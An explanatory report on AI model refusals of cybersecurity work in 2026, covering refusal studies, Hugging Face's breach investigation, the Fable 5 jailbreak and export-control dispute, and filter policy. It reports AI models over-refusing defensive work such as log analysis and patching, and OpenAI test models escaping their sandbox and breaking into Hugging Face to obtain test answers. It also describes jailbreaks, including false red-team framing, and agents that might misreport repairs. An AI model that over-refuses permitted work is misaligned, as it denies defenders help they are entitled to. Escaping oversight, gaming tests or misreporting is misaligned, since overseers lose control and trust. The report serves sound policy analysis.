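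To find out what else triggered refusals, Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict them and scored each program on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the whole request, scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have refused requests whose overall meaning was close to something harmful. If so, avoiding words like "exploit" won't help defenders much, because their requests are still about attacks.

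Most surprisingly, the models refused students more often when they said they were on the "blue team", the defending side, or that the competition was approved. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explicit justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

The raw comparison could mislead, since students may have claimed authorisation mainly when they asked for something risky. The team therefore removed the claims and resubmitted the requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence because the task stayed much the same, but only 5% or 6% of the requests contained a claim, so the fall amounts to roughly ten fewer refusals. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a few refusals might have disappeared without any rewriting. The study's most striking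 figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack words and a claim of authorisation, appears to be based on about ten requests.

System hardening, or tightening a system's settings to give attackers fewer ways in, had the highest refusal rate of any task, although it is among the most defensive kinds of security work. Some of the students' other requests were more ambiguous. One student, practicing for a competition try-out, asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. A developer could reasonably want a model to treat that request with caution.

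The method for detecting refusals was also rough. A program searched each answer for typical phrases, including warnings that information could be misused, so it could count a helpful answer with a warning as a refusal. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and the program agreed with them on 80%. It counted half of those answers as refusals, while the researchers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds. But the program also missed some real refusals, about 5 in every 100 answers it didn't flag. In the full set, it flagged far fewer answers than it left unflagged, so the missed refusals and the false ones could roughly cancel out in the total. The differences between small groups of requests are less certain.

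The study's biggest limitation is that all its models date from 2024. Their refusals came largely from training, whereas separate filters do much of the blocking on the 2026 models, and a filter might treat a claim of authorisation quite differently. The study also doesn't show that refusals hurt the students' results. Its method included comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result for that comparison.

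Earlier tests resemble daily security work even less. According to Campbell and colleagues, CyberSecEval 2 measured false refusals on artificial hacking challenges, and OR-Bench covers excessive refusal in general. FORTRESS measures both excessive refusals and successful jailbreaks. No one appears to have published a comparable study of how the 2026 models respond to real defensive requests.

The companies' own figures fill only part of this gap. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.2 in its chat, coding and office products found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 across all subjects, including drops of 60% in cybersecurity and about 40% in biology. These figures don't include the original block rates. If Fable 5.1 blocked 30% of an incident responder's requests, a 60% cut would leave 12%, which is still a serious problem. If it blocked 2%, most responders would hardly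 notice the blocks that remained. Anthropic said in June that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covered customers of every kind, few of whom do security work.

### The refusals during the Hugging Face investigation

The best-known case from 2026 began when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. The company had reduced the models' refusals and switched off their usual filters to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). On 21 July it disclosed that the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

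Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, identified the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

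Hugging Face first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so none of the attacker's data, or the credentials it referenced, left the company. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a longer technical account from 27 July, also covers the investigation with GLM-5.2. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the models that had "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

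The incident strongly supports the claim that filters confuse defence with attack. The rules Anthropic published that month classify log analysis and incident response as benign, so the blocks were either errors or part of the safety margin. The 2024 models in the student competition refused no log-analysis requests. Hugging Face's log probably caused more trouble because it was full of working attack material, but most logs that matter after a break-in are full of it too.

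The harm from the refusals is harder to estimate. Hugging Face does not report how much time it lost, and it still finished in hours. The company was unusually well prepared to switch because running open-weight models is its business, and a hospital or school would have found switching much harder.

The intruder also had no filters to get around, because OpenAI had removed them. Hugging Face did not know this when it wrote that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it passed its feedback to the developers concerned. It advised other defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves, before they need it.

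Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, is more critical of the developers' programmes: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee co-wrote a review of the incident that gives the same advice, and he warns readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. He points out that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the intrusion, and argues that even a two-day approval process is too slow for an organisation that discovers a break-in today.

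Refusals may cause more trouble as defenders hand work over to AI agents. A person can rephrase a request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may instead fail without anyone noticing, and report a compromised system as repaired. Operators also usually tell a security agent in its instructions that it has permission to analyse threats, and such statements were associated with more refusals in the student data. The team did not test agents, so this remains a prediction. Attackers have also tried to provoke refusals in defenders' AI tools to stop those tools from working.

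### Researchers' complaints, June to November 2026

In June 2026, dozens of security leaders warned in an open letter that the US government's restrictions on Fable 5 could weaken American defences, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported. By July, researchers were also complaining about AI companies' own limits. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* says these limits hinder both people who defend networks and people who research attacks.

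Joining a trusted-access programme did not always solve the problem. InternetUA reported on 27 July that vetted researchers could get a detailed answer to a request one day, and a shortened answer or a complete refusal to the same request on another. This makes a model hard to rely on even if its average refusal rate is low, because a tester cannot promise a client work that the model may refuse to do.

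Some researchers had already moved part of their work off hosted models. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer at Crowdfense, a company that trades in exploits, said his colleagues used the leading hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions. They searched for flaws and wrote exploits on local systems, partly because of the filters and partly because an unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars and Crowdfense does not want the details to leave its own machines. The company might therefore keep that work local even if hosted models had no filters. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, blamed the model developers more directly, saying their policy was pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family.

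These complaints come from people whose work is mostly offensive, and developers intend to block much of that work for unvetted users. A complaint from November, after Anthropic had expanded its programme to three tiers, is harder to dismiss because it comes from a senior product engineer who only wanted to fix a product they owned. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for simple ways to make the product more secure. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line repair, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

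The engineer objected to nearly all of Anthropic's application process: the wait of several working days, the request for an identity document, the loss of any exemption from data retention, and the chance of rejection at the end. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3 through a European hosting service. That model confirmed the flaw, helped repair it, and checked that the repair worked.

Anthropic's July rules count patching as benign, so the block on the one-line repair is hard to defend by the company's own standards. The engineer also complained that Claude would not help test whether published exploits could work against the product. That request is closer to what the filter is meant to catch, and the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme covers checking whether reported flaws are real. We can't tell from one angry blog post how common either problem is, but it does show that some blocked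 users would rather change models than apply for an exemption.

O'Shei raises a different concern about GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model. Open-source maintainers don't have corporate security budgets, and they may face attackers with automated tools for finding flaws before they have comparable tools. Large companies depend on the software they maintain. O'Shei still considers restricted access a practical response to a model that can write exploits as well as repairs, and welcomes the head start it gives those companies.

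### The "safety penalty" and the case for a fallback model

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) turned these complaints into advice for security teams. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, defines the safety penalty as the friction that arises when safeguards designed for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. For example, when a model won't decode disguised malware, an analyst has to do it by hand. He accepts that the same safeguards make sense in an ordinary business and may help keep AI agents under control.

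Part of Bianco's argument is that defenders get less for their money from hosted models than they used to. Most security teams cannot afford to build or run the best models, so they rent them from a few developers. Bianco thinks this was reasonable until recently, because the hosted models were so much better that the refusals were worth putting up with. By August 2026, he argues, open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning, while new hosted models such as Fable had tighter safeguards. New releases could quickly change this part of the argument, and it is weaker for a team whose vetted access gives it a stronger model with looser filters.

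Bianco recommends that organisations monitor how often their models refuse and use the results to plan for what he calls "operational sovereignty". He means that the organisation using an AI system has the final say over what the system may do. In practice, a team would either keep a second model ready for when the first refuses, or use a model that doesn't refuse at all.

Suppose a hospital's security team records every refusal for a month, along with the task and the model. It might find that the hosted model refuses 1% of requests to summarise alerts and 25% of requests to analyse malware. The team could then keep the hosted model for alerts and always send malware to the fallback, so that nobody has to switch models during an emergency. The records could also help the developer. Linder and colleagues want refusal policies to reflect how often legitimate users make each kind of request,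 and security teams are well placed to supply those numbers.

A fallback model also has drawbacks. The hospital needs suitable hardware and someone who can run the model, and Bianco himself notes that most organisations lack Hugging Face's expertise. The hospital could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, as the product engineer did, but would have to trust that company with its data. A model that never refuses also has no safeguard against a careless employee, or against an agent that goes further than its user intended.

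Bianco's claim that attackers pay "none of this penalty" is too strong. Talos itself studied prompts and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that these hackers worked mostly with closed models, including through Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They therefore faced safeguards, although Axios says they got past them easily. Hackers who leave their records exposed are probably more careless than most, so more capable ones may behave differently.

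*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an analysis from June 2026, describes a clear case in which safeguards hindered an investigation but barely slowed the attacker. In more than 1,000 sessions that the attacker ran, Codex produced one policy block and Claude produced nine. The analysts ran into several Claude blocks while building a tool to read the logs. This comparison is rough and is weak evidence about current filters, because the analysts didn't count their own sessions and the attacker used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which predate the stricter filters on Fable 5.

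### The developers' reply

Developers do not deny that their filters stop legitimate work, and Anthropic deliberately sets a safety margin that blocks some of it. When a company releases a model with new abilities, it does not yet know how people will misuse it, and a false positive is usually easier to put right than an attack. On this reasoning, a filter should start strict and become more precise as the developer learns from its mistakes.

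The fall in blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 fits that account, but it also supports the practitioners' argument. If the newer safeguards are as robust as Anthropic says, a better filter could have provided the same protection without more than half of the earlier cybersecurity blocks. Starting strict may still have been reasonable because that filter did not exist yet, but the stricter one hurt defenders in the meantime.

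The developers can also point out that an older, weaker model can still answer after a block, but this did not help the people with the most serious complaints. Both Fable and an Opus model refused Hugging Face's requests, and the product engineer found that the older model also resisted helping.

The developers' best argument is that a filter that accepts a user's claim of authorisation would help anyone willing to make the same claim. In the case with more than 1,000 sessions, the attacker presented the work as a red-team exercise, an attack that a client has authorised as a test. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that Claude wrote a "PENTEST-REPORT" for each successful target, including estimates of what the stolen data was worth. Most of the policy blocks came at this late stage, when the attacker was already inside the companies'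 systems and the models often identified selling stolen data as unlikely to be part of a real test.

That justifies ignoring an unproven claim, but not refusing more often because of one, as the 2024 models did. Campbell and colleagues note that authorisation in real security work is explicit, tied to a person's role and auditable, and they want models to be able to consider it. Trusted-access programmes do a version of this by attaching the proof to an account. Both sides therefore accept that verified authority should count, but they disagree about how much a model should help a defender who hasn't been vetted, such as an engineer fixing a product or a team that discovers a break-in overnight.

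Pogorelec reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without applying to the Cyber Verification Program. They get access through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. This would suit a large company that wants to repair its own software, but it does not offer the same help to a small firm on a cheaper plan or to an incident responder who has to read 17,000 lines from an attack.

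## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's filter on Claude Fable 5 let too much through. Anthropic took the model offline three days after releasing it and brought it back almost three weeks later with a stricter filter. The dispute centred on one set of test results from Amazon. Anthropic, the government and outside security researchers disagreed about whether those results showed a failure.

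### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with the less restricted Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Its launch announcement conceded that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

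Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the filter and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (2026), the finding reached the government partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

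Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including the approved defenders using Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned the filter on the public model.

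### What the Amazon report showed

The fullest outside description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. She helped write the international standards for disclosing such flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

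Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing repairs. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues that the requests were defensive, because defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day. She calls help with that work the most valuable thing a model can offer them. She concludes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence.

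Moussouris was less consistent about whether the researchers had bypassed anything. In her article, she says that helping defenders in this way is not a bypass. But according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*, she told TechCrunch that the method was "a guardrail bypass technique" and that other models often need no bypass because they answer the plain request. The two statements are compatible if the filter failed to enforce Anthropic's rule and the rule prohibited work she thinks it should have allowed.

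Anthropic also considered the finding minor, but its later account was less reassuring. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, describes a demonstration that found a few simple flaws, all previously known. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

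By then, Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the filter's safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

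That comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples were easy, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have unlocked. If weaker models can find a planted flaw, the test can't show how Fable 5 would do with the same technique on a large, well-checked program, where its extra skill would matter. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs. He added that Amazon did not claim otherwise, and that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack.

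The demonstrations seem to have caused most of the alarm. Several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real and that both defenders and attackers can use. The scripts that Moussouris described as testing repairs may be much the same as these proofs of concept, because a test usually has to trigger the flaw to show that the repair has removed it. Jeremy Kahn (2026) writes in Fortune that the method as a whole could also help an attacker to spot flaws.

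The public evidence about the report is rather one-sided, since it comes from Anthropic, a reviewer Anthropic chose, and people who discussed the report, not all of whom had read it. Moussouris and Anthropic agree on the main facts, and anyone with access to the other models and the test code could repeat the comparison. But the administration did not set out its own technical reading for others to check against Anthropic's and Moussouris's.

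### The government's reasons and Amazon's position

In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason than the bypass. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). This helps explain why the government used an export control, which restricts who may receive a technology, to deal with a fault in a filter.

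*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the account of David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between the consumer model and the unrestricted cyber skills of Mythos. He said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but that Amodei refused. Sacks did not accept that a way to operate what he called a cyberweapon could be minor, and he pointed out that Anthropic itself had argued for strict control of Mythos.

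On this view, Amazon did not have to produce a dangerous result to raise concern, because any hole in a filter is a warning when the filter is the main thing keeping a powerful model safe for the public. Three days after launch, nobody knew how far this hole went. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. Officials were worried about what the model could do without the filter, so the fact that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws did not settle the matter for them. Anthropic and Moussouris found that fact decisive because they were judging the output that had passed the filter.

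A practical weakness in the government's case is that no developer knows how to build a filter that stops every jailbreak, so a rule that allowed none would keep every model of this strength off the market. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks, and it warned on 12 June that recalling a model over each narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The administration could reasonably hold Mythos-level models to a higher standard than others, but it had not told developers in advance what that standard was.

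Other motives may have played a part. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the bypass. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

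In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the emergency is harder to explain, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

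Amazon has said almost nothing in public. A spokesperson said that governments often ask a large cloud provider for advice on security risks and that the company does not discuss those conversations. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all leading models, including those from other companies. That concern is closer to Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was not unusual than to an argument for banning it alone. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the controls, and there is no public sign that Amazon asked for them or for a stricter filter.

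### The open letter

Stamos organised an open letter, dated 14 June, to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Axios reported that more than 40 people had signed it by that evening. Kahn counted about 100 signatories the next day, when the letter drew wide attention, and Axios reported nearly 150 on 16 June. The signatories included security staff at Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom, Google and Sophos.

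The letter argues that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Practitioners already did the same work with other models, including open-weight ones, which the United States can't recall. The signatories said the controls took the best tools away from defenders while China's models were improving, and that no real risk justified this. They also said Fable 5's safeguards were so aggressive that security workers joked about them on launch day.

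Two parts of this argument are in tension, because the easier it is to get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi, the less defenders lose when Fable 5 disappears. The letter's argument is stronger if it separates the tasks in Amazon's report, which many models could do, from everything else Fable 5 did better. The controls removed access to all of Fable 5's capabilities to stop a narrow set of tasks that other models could still do.

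The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for judging AI risk, as PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports. They wanted rules made through an open democratic process that drew on independent research and on experts from universities and industry. These requests concern how officials judge a model, and meeting them would not by itself give practitioners a say in how a developer sets its filter.

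The number of signatures shows how strongly practitioners felt about the controls but adds little evidence about the report. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading the report. They objected that no plausible finding of this kind would justify taking such tools from defenders.

Moussouris had seen broad controls harm defenders before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and sharing attack code during a break-in. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. Like the 2026 order, the Wassenaar controls restricted a technique that both attackers and defenders use. But the Wassenaar controls applied to people exchanging information, while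 the 2026 order applied to one company's product, and the government could withdraw the order in days.

People with no stake in Fable 5 also supported the call for a proper process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). On 26 June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that the severity of the bypass was still in dispute two weeks after the order. It recommended a standing government process that would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and only then choose a response. Such a process would have included Anthropic's comparison with weaker models from the start.

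### The repair and its price

Talks in Washington reached an impasse by 16 June, but the two sides kept working on a deal. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. The less restricted model therefore came back first, to organisations the government had approved, while the filtered public version stayed offline. This fits the government's stated worry about who might obtain the technology.

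On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model might give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

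A programmer who asks why an application crashes when someone enters a very long name may be asking about a memory error that an attacker could exploit. The programmer only wants to stop the crash, but a filter trained to detect attempts to find flaws could flag the question. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days of the model's return that it was more restricted on coding tasks.

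The 99% figure Anthropic gave for the filter's benefit applies to one technique, so it is a poor guide to how many harmful requests the filter stops overall. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives, so nobody outside the company can work out how many programmers lost an answer for each attacker the filter stopped.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the benefit was small. Blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. For tasks as easy as those in Amazon's report, an attacker would often get the same help from the fallback. The filter helps mainly on harder code, where Fable 5 would succeed and Opus 4.8 would fail. The harm to defenders is limited for the same reason, since they also lose the most help on hard problems.

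Moussouris thought the repair had confirmed her prediction. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she writes that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos. She wants developers to remove only the safeguards most likely to stop defenders or sharply raise computing costs. She also warns that other American developers now have a reason to make their filters too sensitive, since none wants to be the next to receive such a letter.

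She was right that the repair would block more legitimate work, as Anthropic admitted. Her stronger claim, that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, depends on what counts as a fix. Anthropic blocked the reported technique almost completely, but did so by extending the filter to cover more defensive work, which is the outcome she had objected to.

### Who decided where the new line went

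Outsiders influenced the new filter. Amazon's researchers found the gap, and Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence. The government decided that the gap was unacceptable, kept the public model offline until it was satisfied, and tested the replacement. For those two and a half weeks it had something close to a veto over the filter, which it exercised through an export law rather than any agreed procedure.

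Practitioners who would have to work with the filter had much less influence. Anthropic consulted Moussouris on the report and agreed with her that the behaviour was routine defensive work, but then blocked it anyway. The administration gave her opinion little weight, and a source familiar with its thinking dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Neither Anthropic nor the government has described asking working defenders which coding requests the new filter should allow, or letting them try it before release.

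Amazon's team is a partial exception, since its members are security researchers. They had tested whether the filter could be bypassed, but nothing public shows that they helped decide how much legitimate work it should block. Those blocks would also affect a cloud company with its own approved access to Mythos much less than a small software firm.

If co-design means helping to write the rule or sharing the decision, this was co-design with a government, not with practitioners. Officials could keep Fable 5 off the market if it blocked too little, while defenders could only complain if it blocked too much. The new reporting channels and the planned severity scale for jailbreaks also focused on cases where the model blocked too little. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised a team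 to watch the main submission channels day and night. It announced nothing comparable for false positives beyond the e-mail address in its July rules.

Anthropic later loosened the filter. On 1 September, it released new models and said that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Customers who could switch to another provider may therefore have influenced the filter more than the practitioners who had explained in June what was wrong with it. But Anthropic had said since the launch that it planned to reduce false positives, so it might have loosened the filter without that pressure.

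## How developers and practitioners can set filter policy together

Anthropic and the US government revised Fable 5's filter in June 2026 without involving most of the security practitioners who would have to work with it. Practitioners know things about security work that a developer cannot easily find out alone. The developer has records that practitioners cannot access, showing how people misuse its models across many accounts.

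Suppose a developer's logs show that attackers often ask a model to decode disguised scripts. The developer might decide from the logs alone to block such requests. An incident responder could explain that intruders leave these scripts behind, so investigators have to decode them too. But a responder who has only seen colleagues make the request may underestimate how often criminals make it. A sensible policy on these requests therefore needs both the developer's knowledge of misuse and the responder's knowledge of legitimate work.

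Developers may also have reason to adopt the same rules. A testing firm that uses three companies' models has to learn three sets of limits, while an attacker can just use the model with the loosest ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, proposes a shared minimum built from defences that developers already run. But if every developer adopts the same mistaken rule, a defender refused by one model can no longer turn to another. It is therefore more important for practitioners to help write rules that apply widely.

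### Anthropic's four categories

The rules that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July 2026 give practitioners something specific to argue with. They cover four categories of use.

| Category | What Anthropic wanted the filter to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block everything | Ransomware, programs that wipe data, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, evading security software, sending stolen data out of a network |
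| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users | Penetration testing, bug bounties, writing exploits, guessing or stealing passwords, assessing industrial control or payment systems |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Scanning publicly reachable systems, dark-web research, finding flaws that other tools can already find |
| Benign | Allow, apart from occasional false positives | Secure coding, debugging, patching, setting up firewalls, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart |

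Anthropic separates its top two categories, prohibited and high-risk, by who benefits. It judges that attackers gain far more than defenders from prohibited activities, while high-risk activities are part of security professionals' daily work. Practitioners are better placed than Anthropic to judge how much defenders gain, and the company has said that it might add or remove prohibited items and adjust the filter in response to feedback.

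Practitioners cannot reliably tell from the written policy how the filter will treat requests in the low-risk category. Anthropic is not very worried about these activities, but much of the category falls inside the safety margin. For example, someone who wants to scan a public server can read the rules and still not know whether the filter will allow the request.

Searching for software flaws falls into two categories, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders, who can then fix them, gain more than attackers do. It wants to block searches for very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. Neither a user nor a filter that processes only the request can determine beforehand which kind of flaw a program contains.

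That line also moves whenever another company releases a stronger model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, noted in February 2026 that capabilities considered advanced today may become common in defensive practice. A rule that depends on what other models can do therefore needs a regular review schedule, and Anthropic did not set one.

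### Malware analysis and evasion

In July, Anthropic classified malware reverse engineering as benign. By October, the help page for its Cyber Verification Program warned that filters on the generally available models might interrupt malware analysis. It advised security professionals to apply to the programme if the filters blocked their work.

Anthropic may have changed its policy between July and October, or it may have found that its filters could not reliably enforce it. The difference matters to an analyst at a small hospital whose malware analysis is blocked. If the policy treats that work as benign, the block is a mistake that Anthropic should correct, but if the policy reserves it for vetted users, the analyst has to apply for access and wait.

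The wording of the July rules makes it harder to tell what is allowed. Anthropic prohibits the "modification, or debugging" of malware, presumably meaning help with making a malicious program work better. But as part of ordinary reverse engineering, analysts routinely run malware in a debugger, a tool that executes a program one step at a time, and sometimes alter a sample to study it safely. A malware analyst on the drafting team would probably have spotted the overlap. The team could have written the rule around the model's output, allowing explanations, decoded text and detection rules while blocking a working sample that does more damage than the original.

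Evasion of security software is a harder case because attackers and defenders may want the same program. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders use evasion regularly, but prohibits it because it is so common in real attacks and can do so much harm. The prohibition hinders testers and the makers of security software. A penetration tester who can't get past a client's antivirus learns only whether it stops an unskilled intruder, and the antivirus company needs evasive samples to find out what its product misses.

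Some work on evasion involves only published techniques. An engineer might ask for a rule that detects one of them, or for a list of those the company's sensors don't cover. The answers would mostly help defenders. A program that current security software cannot detect is much more useful to an attacker, and few practitioners would want a model to write one for a stranger. If Anthropic split its entry on evasion along these lines, defenders could do the first kind of work without being vetted, and the second would be reserved for vetted testers.

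### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale alongside the four draft categories. The scale grades how much it matters when someone gets past the filter. Developers need such a grade because they can't prevent every jailbreak or treat each one as an emergency. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

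A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist, including other public models. The top score of 4 means that the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up an expert. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
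- Ease of weaponization is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

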